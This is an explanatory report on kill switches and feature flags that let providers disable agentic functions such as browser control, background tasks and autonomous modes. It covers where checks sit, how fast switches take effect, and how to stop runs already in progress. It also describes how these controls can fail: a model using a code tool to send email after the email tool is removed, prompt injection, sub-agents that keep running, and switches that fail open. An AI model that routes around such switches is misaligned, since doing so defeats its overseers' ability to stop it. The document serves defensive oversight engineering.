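# Feature flags and kill switches for disabling agentic functions in deployed AI products

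## What are feature flags and kill switches, and what makes a chatbot an agent?

A feature flag is a setting that software reads while running to determine whether one of its functions is on or off. The setting is stored outside the program code, so an operator can change it without installing anything new. A kill switch is a feature flag used to disable a function quickly in an emergency. Both are ordinary tools of web engineering. O'Reilly's short book on managing feature flags traces the practice to the late 2000s, when fast-moving teams wanted to work on half-finished code without disrupting their users.

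AI companies have a newer reason to want feature flags and kill switches. Products that began as chatbots, which answer a message and then wait, now also browse websites, run code, read email, remember earlier conversations and work unsupervised for long stretches. These functions are agentic because they let an AI product take actions, continue without a new user message, or carry state between sessions. If one turns out to have a dangerous fault, the provider can try to switch it off and leave ordinary chat running.

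### Deploying code and releasing a function

Deploying code means installing it on the machines that serve users, while releasing a function means letting users reach it. Shore and Warden (2021) point out in *Feature Flags* that many teams do both at once, so everything in a branch of code goes live when the team installs it.

A feature flag lets a company install code without making the function available to users. A company could install the code for browser control on Monday with the flag off, turn the flag on for its own staff on Wednesday, and open the function to 1% of users the week after. Hodgson (2017) describes a similar rollout in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, the standard article on the subject. If the function malfunctions, an operator turns the flag off, and the code stays installed but unused. Without a flag, the fault continues while engineers edit the program, test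 a new version and install it everywhere.

In code, a flag is little more than an "if":

```
function answer(user, conversation):
    tools = []
    if flag_is_on("browser_control", user, if_unreadable = false):
        add browser_tool to tools
    return run_model(conversation, tools)
```

The program looks up the flag on every request, so once a new value reaches the server, it applies to later requests without a restart. The lookup includes the user because one flag can hold different values for different people. The last argument is the value to use when the program cannot read the flag. Datadog's *Kill Switches*, the manual for a commercial flag product, recommends "true" so that a network problem does not turn off a working feature. That is sensible for a shopping page but much less obviously right for a function that can send email in a user's name, which is why the example above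 uses "false".

Hodgson calls flags "toggles" and sorts them by how long they last and how often the on-or-off decision changes. Release toggles hide unfinished code, and he says a team should delete them after a week or two. Experiment toggles split users into groups to compare two versions, and last for hours or weeks. Permission toggles ("permissioning" in his text) limit a function to certain users, such as paying customers, and can stay for years. Operations toggles let the people who run a service disable or degrade a function when it causes trouble in production. Most of these are short-lived, but Hodgson notes that many systems keep a handful almost indefinitely as kill switches. Kill switches have to change fast, so he rules out any design that requires a new release to flip one.

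His kill switches were meant for heavy load. For example, operators might turn off a recommendations panel when the servers are struggling, and one online retailer shut down many non-critical features just before a popular product went on sale. Later definitions are broader. Spotify's *What is a Kill Switch?*, also from a seller of flag software, describes a switch that is for any emergency, stays in the code permanently, and may first be used years after the feature shipped. Using one to disable a dangerous AI function extends the idea further, but a delay can do more harm, because an agent that keeps acting for a minute can send messages and delete files, while a recommendations panel turned off a minute late only wastes some server time.

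The position of the check also matters more for a safety switch. Fowler's *Feature Flag* (2010) advises programmers to guard only the entry points to a feature, such as the home page link to it. Hodgson observes that the feature may then still be accessible at a web address that users have no way of discovering. That is fine for an unfinished survey page, but a safety switch needs an enforcement point, a component that checks the flag and can block the action itself.

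### The parts of a chat product

Researchers have not agreed on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, emphasises language models directing their own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent prefer to grade systems along five dimensions (interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time). An operator can use a switch without settling on a definition, since a switch acts on one function at a time, but does need to know which parts of the product each function runs on.

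Chatbots and agents are both built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The model has no memory between calls. According to *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, a model samples a new answer each time and retains only what the calling software sends back to it. A chatbot appears to follow a conversation because the software resends the whole conversation with every new message.

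The context window is all the text the model can draw on for one answer, including the answer itself as it grows. It has a fixed size limit, which engineers count in tokens, or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for most of the company's recent models. Everything in the request counts towards the limit, including instructions, messages, documents, the results of earlier actions and the descriptions of the available tools.

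The orchestrator is the software that sends context to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results to it. Much of the literature uses the broader term "harness" instead. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a state store, and a layer of checks and permissions.

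A tool call is a model's structured request for the surrounding software to do something, such as open a page or run code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's software sends the model the question and a description of a tool named get_weather. The model outputs the tool's name and the argument "Paris". The software looks up the weather and sends back 25 degrees, which the model uses to write the user's answer.

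The last two parts of the product are the memory store, a database or set of files that holds notes for later conversations, and the scheduler, which starts work at a set time or when an event occurs.

### One request, followed twice

Suppose a user asks the product to find a restaurant for Friday's team dinner, book a table, and check on Thursday that the booking still stands.

In plain chat, the orchestrator puts its standing instructions and the user's message into the context window and calls the model once. The model generates text with advice on what to consider for a group, perhaps some restaurants from its training data, and a suggestion to ring ahead on Thursday. The orchestrator displays this text and does nothing more until the user types again.

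As an agent task, the same message sets off a longer sequence.

1. The orchestrator reads the memory store, finds a note that two colleagues are vegetarian, and puts the note into the context window with the message and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The model outputs a tool call for the calendar. The orchestrator runs it and adds the result (everyone is free from seven) to the context.
3. The orchestrator calls the model again with everything gathered so far. This time the output is a web search, and on the following call an instruction to open a restaurant's booking page in a browser.
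4. The model outputs a tool call that would submit the booking form. The orchestrator holds it until the user approves.
5. The model outputs a tool call that sets a task for Thursday, and after that a plain message reporting the booking. An output with no tool call in it ends the loop.
6. On Thursday the scheduler starts a new run, although nobody has typed anything.

By the end of step 5, the agent has called the model six times, compared with once for plain chat. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds that the agent programs Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw broadly follow the same cycle: build the context, call the model, route the output to a final answer or a tool, collect the result, and check whether the context has grown too long.

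| Component | Plain chat | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One call per message | Many calls per message |
| Context window | Instructions and conversation | The same, plus tool descriptions, tool results and notes |
| Orchestrator | One pass | A loop that runs until no tool call remains |
| Tools | Not in use | Calendar, search, browser |
| Memory store | Not in use | Supplies notes from earlier conversations |
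| Scheduler | Not in use | Starts the Thursday run |

Only the agent task uses the last three rows. The distinction is somewhat less clear in commercial products, since many of them search the web or insert saved notes in what looks to the user like ordinary chat.

### Five agentic functions

In an autonomous mode, the product can repeat the loop towards a goal without a new message from the user. The model's output determines each next step. The number of steps and the need for approval vary widely between products, and engineers grade this freedom in autonomy levels. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT agent, a mode of ChatGPT that acts on the user's behalf, asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and requires the user to watch it work on certain sites.

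Computer use means operating a desktop or browser through its ordinary interface, as a person would. It gives broader access than a purpose-built tool. A calendar tool can access the calendar, whereas a browser in which the user has signed in can access whatever the account can. The same help page lists emails, files and account settings. Computer use is still technically a tool. Anthropic publishes tool descriptions named "computer" and "browser", and the developer's application performs the actions.

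Background tasks start or continue while the user is away. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run once or repeatedly, watch for changes, or respond to events, and OpenAI's *Tasks* (2025) adds that results arrive by push notification or email. OpenAI limits the number of active tasks by plan, from 3 on the free plan to 15 on Pro and Enterprise, so it already controls this function account by account.

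Persistent memory carries information from one conversation into another. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes a user who states a preference on Tuesday. The model includes a note of it in its output, and the product stores the note. On Thursday, the product inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message, though the model has not changed since Tuesday.

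Long sessions let a single conversation or run continue past the limit of the context window. The usual method is compaction, in which the software has the model summarise everything so far when the window is nearly full, then replaces the full history with the summary. The summary can omit details. Long sessions fit the definition of an agentic function least well, because a person can also have a very long chat in which the product only talks. They are included because an agent cannot work for hours without compaction or a similar method.

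### Why the functions can go while the model stays

All five are part of the software around the model. The orchestrator sends the list of tools with each request, so leaving the browser tool off that list makes it unavailable to the model. OpenAI's interface has a setting that imitates an empty list even when the developer has sent a full one. More generally, according to *Phronix*, an agent can do only what the harness presents to the model at that step. If the model still outputs a call to a missing tool, the call is only text until some software acts on it. As Guo and colleagues put it, "a proposal is not an executed action". Memory and scheduling can be turned off similarly, at least in principle, if the software stops inserting notes or starting runs.

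A chatbot without tools is still useful. Anthropic says that summarising, translating and answering general-knowledge questions need no tool. Questions about current prices or today's weather do need one, so the chatbot will be worse on anything recent.

How easily a company can disable one part of an agent without disrupting the rest depends on how it built the product. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design for hosted agents that kept the orchestrator, the session record and the workspace for running code in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost, and every session had to wait for a container to start, even if it never ran any code. The engineers then separated the three parts so that a container starts only when a tool call needs it, and the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%. The change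 also closed a security gap, because code written by the model had run in the same container as access credentials and now cannot reach them. It also makes functions easier to switch off, since a session can now answer with no workspace attached, which was impossible in the old design.

A flag removes the model's means of acting but doesn't change its abilities. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning and tool use into the model. Changing the tool list doesn't remove those skills. Switching off agentic functions also doesn't help with faults in the text, such as dangerous instructions given in plain chat.

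For a fault of that kind, the provider has to replace the model, which changes every answer for every user and leaves the tools connected to the new model. The replacement can also cause problems in the software around it. Anthropic had added context resets to its orchestrator because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed. That mismatch was harmless, but a provider replacing a model in a hurry has little time to look for others. Closing the service avoids this problem and stops any fault that depends on new requests, but it also cuts off everyone who only wanted a translation.

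## Where can a function be switched off, and how fast does the switch act?

A tool call passes through several pieces of software before it affects the outside world, and an operator can put a check at any of them. In the restaurant example, the user types a message into the interface, and the model calls a tool from the list it received to submit the booking form. The orchestrator runs the call, possibly through a gateway that inspects every call, and the form reaches the restaurant's website over the provider's network and under the user's login. A check early on this path is easy to add but also easy to get around, while a check at the end stops far more, sometimes including functions the operator wanted to keep.

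### Five places for a check

The simplest measure is to hide the button that starts an agent task. This stops most people from starting new tasks, but anyone who sends the same request directly to the provider's server can still start one. It also doesn't stop Thursday's check on the booking, which the scheduler starts without the button. If the button disappears only in a new version of a phone app, many users will keep the old version for months. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Meta controls its phone apps remotely, reports that 27% of installations of Meta's largest Android app came from releases more than 77 days old, and 5% from releases more than 504 days old.

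A provider can also leave the browser tool off the model's list, as the previous section described, so that new runs normally do not call it. In a run that began before the change, the context window may already contain the tool's description and several browser calls, so the model may well output another. The model may also get the same result with a different tool. For example, an agent that has no email tool but can run code could write a short program that sends an email.

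Telling the model not to use a tool is weaker still. The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. A model can hallucinate a harmful action, and attackers can plant commands in a web page or email that the agent reads (prompt injection). The provider's instruction and the attacker's command both reach the model as tokens in the same context window, and models do not reliably separate commands from data. Software that refuses the call on the server avoids this problem because it compares the name of the requested tool with the flag, and no text in the context window can change the result.

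The orchestrator is the first place where a check can block the action itself. The sample program in the previous section reads the flag only once, when the user's message arrives, so a three-hour run could use the old value until it ends. Reading the flag again before each tool call prevents this. A company with several products may have several orchestrators, though, and AWS warns that checks scattered through the code of many agents and tools are hard to audit. An orchestrator can also check only the calls it handles. If the call is "run this program" and the program then opens a website, the orchestrator's check on the browser tool never runs.

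A gateway is a separate service between the orchestrator and the tools. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's product for hosting agents, the gateway checks each call and its arguments against rules kept outside the agent's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced this rule checking in March 2026. One rule covers every agent that uses the gateway, and it can limit a function without switching it off, for instance by allowing refunds only below $500. The gateway also leaves out of the model's tool list any tool that the rules would always refuse, so a single rule change acts at two of the five places. However, an agent with its own direct connection to a tool bypasses the rules.

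The last places to switch off a function are its credentials and network access. If the operator revokes the access token an agent uses to log in to a mail service, the service rejects any call that got past the earlier checks. Blocking outgoing connections likewise stops programs the model has written from reaching outside services. Both measures can disable more than intended, because the same token may also give access to the user's calendar, and blocking the network may break the web search that many people use in ordinary chat. Revoking a token may also take effect late, since some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer whether it is still valid. No check, here or earlier, can recall an email that has already been sent.

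### The AWS guidance on switching off one capability

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* is a page of design guidance for people who build agents. It calls taking a whole agent offline to fix one misbehaving feature disproportionate, and recommends feature flags at the gateway instead. The flags are rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions that AWS developed. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes rules for emergencies. Adapted to the booking form, with invented names, such a rule would look like this:

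```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Browser___submit_form",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"consumer-gateway"
);
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway (in practice, a long identifier). If the rule has no condition on the principal, it applies to everyone. If the operator also removes the conditions on the action and the resource, the rule blocks every tool call.

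Cedar has two properties that suit a kill switch. It denies anything that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, whatever order they are in. In an emergency, an operator can therefore add one "forbid" rule without finding and editing the existing "permit" rules. The drawback is that if one customer has to keep the function, the exception must be written into the "forbid" rule itself, because adding a "permit" rule would not override it.

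Teams can write an emergency rule before they need it. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* keeps one next to the ordinary rules and recommends putting both under version control. However, the rules on that page refer to a target called "RefundTarget", while the code that sets up the gateway names it "RefundTool". A deny rule with the wrong name would not match the tool. Cedar checks rules against the tools that exist, which should catch this kind of error. Another check could block a full emergency shutdown, because AWS lists rules that deny everything among the mistakes its analysis detects. An operator should find out in advance whether the strict setting accepts such a rule.

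The gateway also has a LOG_ONLY mode that records what the rules would have decided but lets every call through. This is useful for testing a new rule on real traffic, but if the gateway is left in this mode, a deny rule won't block any calls.

Every capability also needs a fallback, according to the AWS guidance. Without one, switching off a tool can make the whole agent fail. In AWS's examples, semantic search falls back to keyword search, complex reasoning to simpler rules, and live data to saved values. AWS advises teams to document each fallback next to its capability, so that operators know what a switch will do before they flip it. It also advises them to test that the fallback runs without errors and gives acceptable results.

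All three examples involve finding or working out information, where a worse answer can replace a better one. Actions such as sending an email are harder because they have no lower-quality substitute. The nearest equivalent is to hand the last step back to the user. The product could show a draft for the user to send, or give the restaurant's telephone number and the free times it found in the calendar. The refusal returned to the model should also state that the function is off and what to offer instead. A bare error message could lead the model to look for another way to complete the task, as agents do when a web page fails to load.

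Users need an explanation too, and AWS counts leaving them without one among the common mistakes.

The guidance also recommends that teams record which capabilities are off and how often each fallback runs, and set an alarm for when a fallback runs more often than usual. If the browser's fallback normally runs in 2% of tasks but jumps to 15% when nobody has touched the switch, something has probably broken, and the operators can investigate before users complain. The alarm would not detect an agent that successfully emails the wrong people, because the function hasn't failed and so no fallback runs.

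In its guidance, AWS says that changes to gateway rules "propagate quickly" but gives no figure. For finer control inside the agent's own code, it suggests a configuration service with local caching, where agents pick up a change within seconds.

### How a new value reaches the enforcement points

Large services read flags too often to query a central database each time. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) reports that Facebook's web servers made billions of flag checks a second in 2014 and 2015. Each server therefore keeps a local copy of the settings, called a cache, and the propagation time depends on how a new value reaches that copy.

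One method is polling, in which each machine fetches the current values at a fixed interval. If the interval is 60 seconds, a change reaches a machine after 30 seconds on average and 60 at most. ConfigCat, a commercial flag product, has a default cache lifetime of 60 seconds, according to its documentation, *Polling Modes & Caching*. Customers can set the lifetime to anything from one second to about 68 years.

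The other method is to push updates. The flag service keeps a connection open to each machine and sends the new value immediately. Harness, another seller of flag software, says the delay is a few hundred milliseconds. But a machine that is disconnected when the update is sent can miss it. LaunchDarkly, which began with polling and later moved to pushed updates, lists as an advantage of polling that a client that missed a message would get it at the next poll. A provider can use both methods, pushing updates for speed and having machines poll at longer intervals to pick up any they missed.

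Delays add up when one cache reads from another. Cloudflare warns in its documentation that a change to Workers KV, its data store for developers, may take 60 seconds or more to appear in other locations on its worldwide network. If a company kept its flags there and its orchestrator cached them for another 60 seconds, some agents could continue for two minutes or more after the operator flipped the switch.

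A few large operators have published figures for their own systems. Facebook's Configerator, described in a paper by Tang and colleagues, pushes settings through a tree of servers. *Location-Aware Distribution* describes a later system that Facebook built because large updates could take tens of seconds to arrive. Plouviez's *Introducing Quicksilver* describes Cloudflare's equivalent. Meta's MobileConfig does the same job for phone apps, which normally fetch new settings at most once every four hours.

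| System | Destination | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Configerator (Tang and colleagues) | Hundreds of thousands of servers | About 15 seconds, after a trial of about 10 minutes |
| Location-Aware Distribution (Facebook) | Millions of servers | Under 5 seconds (design target) |
| Quicksilver (Plouviez) | Data centres in 200 cities | "Within seconds" |
| MobileConfig, normal fetch (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues) | Phone apps | 26% of reads return the new value after 4 hours, 85% after 24 hours |
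| MobileConfig, emergency push | Phone apps | 40% after 4 hours, 92% after 24 hours |
| MobileConfig, emergency push and forced restart | Phone apps | Near 100% soon after the push (inferred, not measured) |

A change to a flag can reach a company's own servers in seconds but take more than a day to reach its users' phones. Pushing the new value to phones has a limited effect in Meta's apps, because they keep using any value they have already read until the next restart. The engineers designed them that way so that a button would not change colour while someone was looking at it. In 2016 a developer accidentally set the number of comments to fetch in one app to zero. Meta quickly corrected the value on its servers, but most phones took more than a day to apply it. The company then built an emergency push, which it uses about once a quarter, nearly always with a forced restart. An AI provider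 can avoid most of these problems by checking the flag on its servers, which also works for people using a two-year-old version of the app.

Nearly all of the time in the Configerator figure comes from canary testing, in which Facebook first applied a change to a small group of servers and watched for problems. The change then took 5 seconds to enter the shared store, 5 seconds to reach the distribution system and about 4.5 seconds to reach the servers. Skipping the canary test would make a kill switch about 40 times faster, but it would also remove a check for faulty settings. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius*, an account of Meta's safety systems, points out that a faulty setting spreads just as quickly as a good one and can break the tools that engineers need to undo it.

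Cloudflare suffered global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025, and identified the ability to change settings worldwide within seconds as the main thing the two had in common. It decided to roll out configuration changes in stages, as it already did with new software. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that this work is complete and that it included revising the company's emergency "break glass" procedures. A provider that uses staged rollouts for all its flags will also slow down its kill switches. A reasonable compromise is to test the "off" value in stages before an emergency, and to send it everywhere at once during one. Meta has a separate fast route of this sort, its emergency push, alongside a normal rollout that takes four and a half hours.

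### When the flag service is unreachable

If a machine cannot reach the flag service, it can keep using the last value it received. Facebook's servers store their settings on disk and can read them even if every part of Configerator has failed. Cloudflare requires each of its data centres to keep serving websites when it loses contact with central control. Keeping the last value is sensible for nearly every setting, since a network fault should not change how a website behaves.

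If a server loses contact with the flag service just before the operator flips a kill switch, it keeps the function on until the connection returns, even though the operator's dashboard shows the flag as off. The function stays off if the server loses contact just after the flip.

A newly started machine may have no saved value, in which case it uses the fallback written in the program. If that fallback is "true", as Datadog recommends, the switch fails open. Suppose an operator turns off browser control at noon, the flag service breaks down at one, and the company starts 50 extra servers at two. With that fallback and no saved value, the new servers will offer browser control.

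Whole groups of devices can return to their defaults in the same way. Meta had programmed its apps to treat an unusually large number of emergency changes as a sign of damaged storage and reset every setting to its default. In a 2021 drill, the company used emergency pushes to switch off many non-essential features at once. The number of changes crossed the threshold, and many phones reverted to the defaults. If a dangerous function is on by default, an accident like this turns it back on during an emergency.

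### Permissions that expire

An ordinary kill switch leaves the function on until a message arrives to turn it off. The provider can instead make the function depend on a short-lived permission, often called a lease. A central service issues the permission for, say, five minutes and renews it every minute. Before each tool call, the enforcement point checks that it holds an unexpired permission. To turn the function off, the operator stops the renewals, and the permission expires within five minutes. A server that loses contact with the central service cannot renew its permission either, so the function also stops there within five minutes (it "fails closed").

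MobileConfig has a related option that can stop an app from starting with settings older than a chosen limit until it has fetched new ones. A 48-hour limit would never delay someone who opens the app daily. By default, Meta's apps set no limit. The company is confident that it can correct harmful settings with an emergency push, and waiting for a full set of settings would add about 2.5 seconds to the start of its largest app.

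Expiring permissions make the function less available because it depends on the central service. With the numbers above, every server has between four and five minutes left on its permission at any moment, so users don't notice a three-minute breakdown of the central service. A 30-minute breakdown turns the function off everywhere for about 25 minutes, even though the function itself has no fault. With a default-on kill switch, users would notice nothing during the same breakdown, but the operator would be unable to turn the function off until it ended.

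A longer permission reduces these interruptions but lets a disconnected server run for longer. A one-hour permission would have outlasted the 30-minute breakdown, but an agent cut off from central control could act for up to an hour after the operator decided to switch it off. Running several copies of the central service makes breakdowns rarer but costs more.

The choice can differ by function. Chat needs no permission, so it keeps working in either case. An expiring permission makes most sense for functions that can do lasting harm in minutes, such as sending messages, spending money or deleting files. For a tool that only looks up train times, losing the service for 25 minutes is probably worse than a late switch-off. A permission can also expire halfway through a task, so agents need a safe way to stop.

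### Adding up the delay

The propagation time is only one part of how long a fault can continue. The whole delay, or time to effect, is a sum:

```
time to effect = detection + decision + propagation + stopping in-flight work
```

Detection lasts from the first harmful action until a person or a monitoring program detects it. Decision lasts from then until someone changes the flag. Propagation lasts from that change until every enforcement point applies the new value. The last term is the time it takes to stop runs that are already under way.

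In an example with invented numbers, a provider runs 10,000 agents that each make 6 tool calls a minute, or 60,000 calls a minute in total. If the new flag value takes 60 seconds to reach every enforcement point, the agents can make up to 60,000 more calls after the operator flips the switch. If the machines poll at random moments, the figure would be closer to 30,000, because the average machine receives the change after 30 seconds. If the whole process takes 2.5 hours, as it did in an OpenAI delay described in a later section, the agents make 9 million calls.

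Most of those calls would do no harm. If the fault affects one call in 10,000, the 60-second delay allows 6 harmful calls and the 2.5-hour delay allows 900. If it affects every call to a tool that deletes files, even the 60-second delay could do serious damage.

Suppose the 2.5 hours consist of 100 minutes for detection, 40 for the decision, one for propagation and nine for stopping the runs. Cutting propagation from 60 seconds to 5 would prevent 55,000 calls, while deciding ten minutes sooner would prevent 600,000. A provider whose flags already reach its servers within a minute will usually gain more from better monitoring and from settling in advance who can flip the switch than from faster flag software.

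An AI provider still has to verify that changes actually take effect within a minute. Plouviez writes that delays in distributing settings are hard to detect because everything appears to work until someone notices that changes are not taking effect. Cloudflare measures the delay by regularly writing a heartbeat at the top of its distribution system and calculating on each server how old the latest one is. An AI provider could do the same at every enforcement point to find machines that have stopped receiving updates before it needs to turn anything off.

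## What does it take to stop autonomous modes, computer use and background tasks?

Once a flag has reached every enforcement point, no agent can call the disabled tool. But some agents will be partway through a job at that moment, and someone has to deal with the work they leave unfinished.

Suppose a user has asked an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon from 12 to 14 May. The agent has paid £180 for a flight but has not booked a hotel. A sub-agent, a second agent working on part of the job, is comparing hotels. The scheduler holds a task to check in online on 11 May. The provider then discovers a fault and activates the kill switch.

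### How much work is in flight

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025, although these turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January.

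Letting every run finish can allow many more tool calls, even with a median of 45 seconds, because a long run is more likely than a short one to be under way at any given moment. In a simplified case, 999 of every 1,000 turns last 45 seconds and one lasts 45 minutes. The long turn takes up 2,700 of the 47,655 seconds of work, so nearly 6% of the turns in progress at any moment are long ones. If the 10,000 agents from the previous section, each making 6 tool calls a minute, all finish their turns, they make about 98,000 more calls, roughly 76,000 of them from fewer than 600 long runs. The real number is probably higher, because half of all turns last longer than the median.

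Anthropic also looked at 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, almost 800 of the 98,000 calls would be irreversible. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that buys plane tickets probably makes a higher share of irreversible calls. The run lengths come from interactive sessions with a coding tool, so they are weak evidence about scheduled tasks, which can run with nobody waiting for the result.

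### The stopping sequence

An operator who wants to stop all of this work can take six steps:

1. Refuse new runs, whether a person, a schedule or another agent requests them.
2. Pause or abort the runs in progress.
3. Stop their sub-agents.
4. Cancel schedules and any triggers waiting in a queue.
5. Revoke login sessions and credentials.
6. Tell each user what the agent left half done.

The operator refuses new runs first because otherwise they would keep replacing the stopped ones. Sub-agents need their own step because each is a separate run. If the operator stops only the main Lisbon agent, the sub-agent may keep comparing hotels, or even book one if it has the tools. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosted agents, an interrupt that names one thread stops only that thread. An interrupt that names no thread goes to every unarchived thread in the session, according to Anthropic's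 interface reference.

Operators need to stop running agents before clearing schedules, because an agent that is still running could create new schedules after the old ones are cleared. Since 23 October 2026, developers using OpenAI's Agents API, its programming interface for hosted agents, have been able to let an agent schedule its own follow-ups, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

Revoking credentials is easy to get wrong. In September OpenAI gave administrators a setting that blocks the creation of new API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach its models, but existing keys keep working, including any that are stolen or misused. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that ChatGPT workspace agents, which teams in a company build and share, generally use a shared connection to other apps when working in the messaging service Slack, because Slack cannot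 pause the run while each user logs in. Revoking one employee's access would therefore not disconnect such an agent.

For the last step, the provider needs a record of which calls succeeded. In the example, the message could read: "We have turned off automatic booking. Your flight to Lisbon is confirmed and cost £180. You do not have a hotel. You will need to check in yourself on 11 May." OpenAI warns developers that a completed turn doesn't guarantee that every tool worked. Its logs for workspace agents record separately when an agent requests a call to a connected app and when the call completes, so a request with no completion should be investigated. Those logs can take up to about half an hour to appear, which is too slow for a user at an airport, so the provider should use its live records.

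Deleting a session is a poor way to stop it because deletion destroys the records needed for that message. Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that deleting a session in Claude Managed Agents permanently removes its events and the files it produced, and that the operator must interrupt a running session before deleting it. OpenAI likewise directs developers who want to stop current work but keep the conversation to cancel the active turn.

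### Finish, pause or abort

Letting the run finish gives the tidiest result, because the agent books the hotel and the user has a complete trip. This is the right choice when the fault is unlikely to do harm in the remaining steps, for example if the provider is withdrawing the mode because it is slow and expensive. But if web pages can trick the agent into paying a stranger, the provider should stop the run before the next step, which is a payment. A time limit of, say, five minutes would let most short runs finish and keep the 45-minute ones from delaying the shutdown.

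Pausing an agent means stopping it at a safe point between tool calls, after the orchestrator has received the last call's result and saved the agent's progress. If the agent was booking a trip, the user might have a flight but no hotel, and the provider has a record of what was and wasn't booked. Either the user takes over or the agent resumes once the provider has fixed the fault. Pausing is the best default when the provider does not yet know which runs the fault affects.

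However, a paused plan goes out of date. After two days, the hotel may be full and the airline may no longer offer free cancellation. A paused run therefore needs an expiry date, and the agent should check prices and availability again before continuing. Safe points are also harder to find when an agent makes several calls at once. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, can keep working while a developer's tools are still running, so the orchestrator has to either wait for all of them to finish or pause with some of their outcomes unknown.

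Aborting ends the run immediately, even mid-action. Suppose the operator had flipped the switch earlier, two seconds after the agent submitted the payment form and before the airline replied. A pause would wait for the reply, but an abort would leave the provider unsure whether the user had paid, and trying again could buy a second ticket.

Some services prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a unique label that a program sends with a request. If the same label arrives twice, the service treats the second request as a repeat. OpenAI's Agents API uses these keys for messages to an agent, and a payment service could use them for charges. An agent that fills in a web form usually has no such key, so a person has to check the airline account for the booking.

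Aborting is still right when each further second could do more harm than this uncertainty, as when an agent is deleting files or sending private data to an attacker. The provider can also choose differently for each tool. It could abort anything that involves a payment but let the hotel comparison finish, because comparing hotels does no damage.

The stop command in a product may not match any of these choices exactly. When a developer interrupts a Claude Managed Agents session, the model's response stops immediately, but the interrupt can take longer to apply if tool calls are running, according to Anthropic's *Session event stream*. The developer's program gets a reply as soon as the interrupt enters the queue, so the reply does not prove that the agent has stopped. An interrupted session also gives the same stop reason, "end_turn", as one that finished normally, so the developer has to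 look for the interrupt event in the session's history to tell them apart. An operator who needs a true abort should also cut the agent's network access or credentials.

### Undoing completed steps

A compensating action is a new action, such as cancelling a booking, that reverses an earlier one. Software normally undoes the most recent step first, because later steps tend to depend on earlier ones. If the Lisbon agent had also booked the hotel and emailed the conference organiser, the provider would send the organiser a correction, then cancel the hotel and then the flight.

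In the example, only the flight booking needs reversing, and whether that helps depends on the fare. The user gets £180 back if the ticket is refundable, or £130 if the airline charges a £50 cancellation fee. If the ticket is non-refundable, cancelling leaves the user with no flight and no refund, which is worse than doing nothing. Even with a full refund, rebooking the same seat an hour later may cost £260.

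The user also still wants to go to Lisbon and can probably book a hotel by hand in ten minutes, so the provider should keep the flight booked, explain what happened and offer to cancel. Automatic reversal makes more sense when the fault caused the purchase, as when the agent bought a ticket for the wrong month. Some actions, such as sending an email, can be corrected but not reversed.

Compensating actions also conflict with the rest of the shutdown. The agent booked the flight with its browser tool, which is now off, and turning a faulty tool back on to cancel the booking would be unwise. The provider needs staff who can cancel bookings, or a fixed program that can do it without the model. Revoking the agent's access to the airline account locks that program out too. The provider could keep a narrower credential that allows only cancellations, if the airline offers one. If an attacker may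 have the login, the provider should revoke it immediately and leave any cancellation to the user.

The software has to save the booking reference and the cancellation deadline at the time of purchase, because an aborted agent cannot supply them later. OpenAI leaves much of this preparation to its customers. Its overview of workspace agents says that administrators should define their expectations for rollback and incident response before broadly rolling out any agent that can write to external systems.

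### Returning an autonomous mode to step-by-step approval

A provider can switch off an autonomous mode without removing the agent. The product goes back to asking the user before each action, so the Lisbon agent could find a hotel, show its price and cancellation terms, and book it only if the user agrees. Claude Code asks for approval by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users would therefore notice the change most.

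Too many approval requests can also defeat their purpose. If every tool call needed approval, an agent making 6 calls a minute would produce 270 requests in a 45-minute run, and few people would read the two-hundredth with care. It is better to ask only about actions with consequences. By default, ChatGPT workspace agents need a person's approval for actions that change something in another system, though the agent's builder can change that setting.

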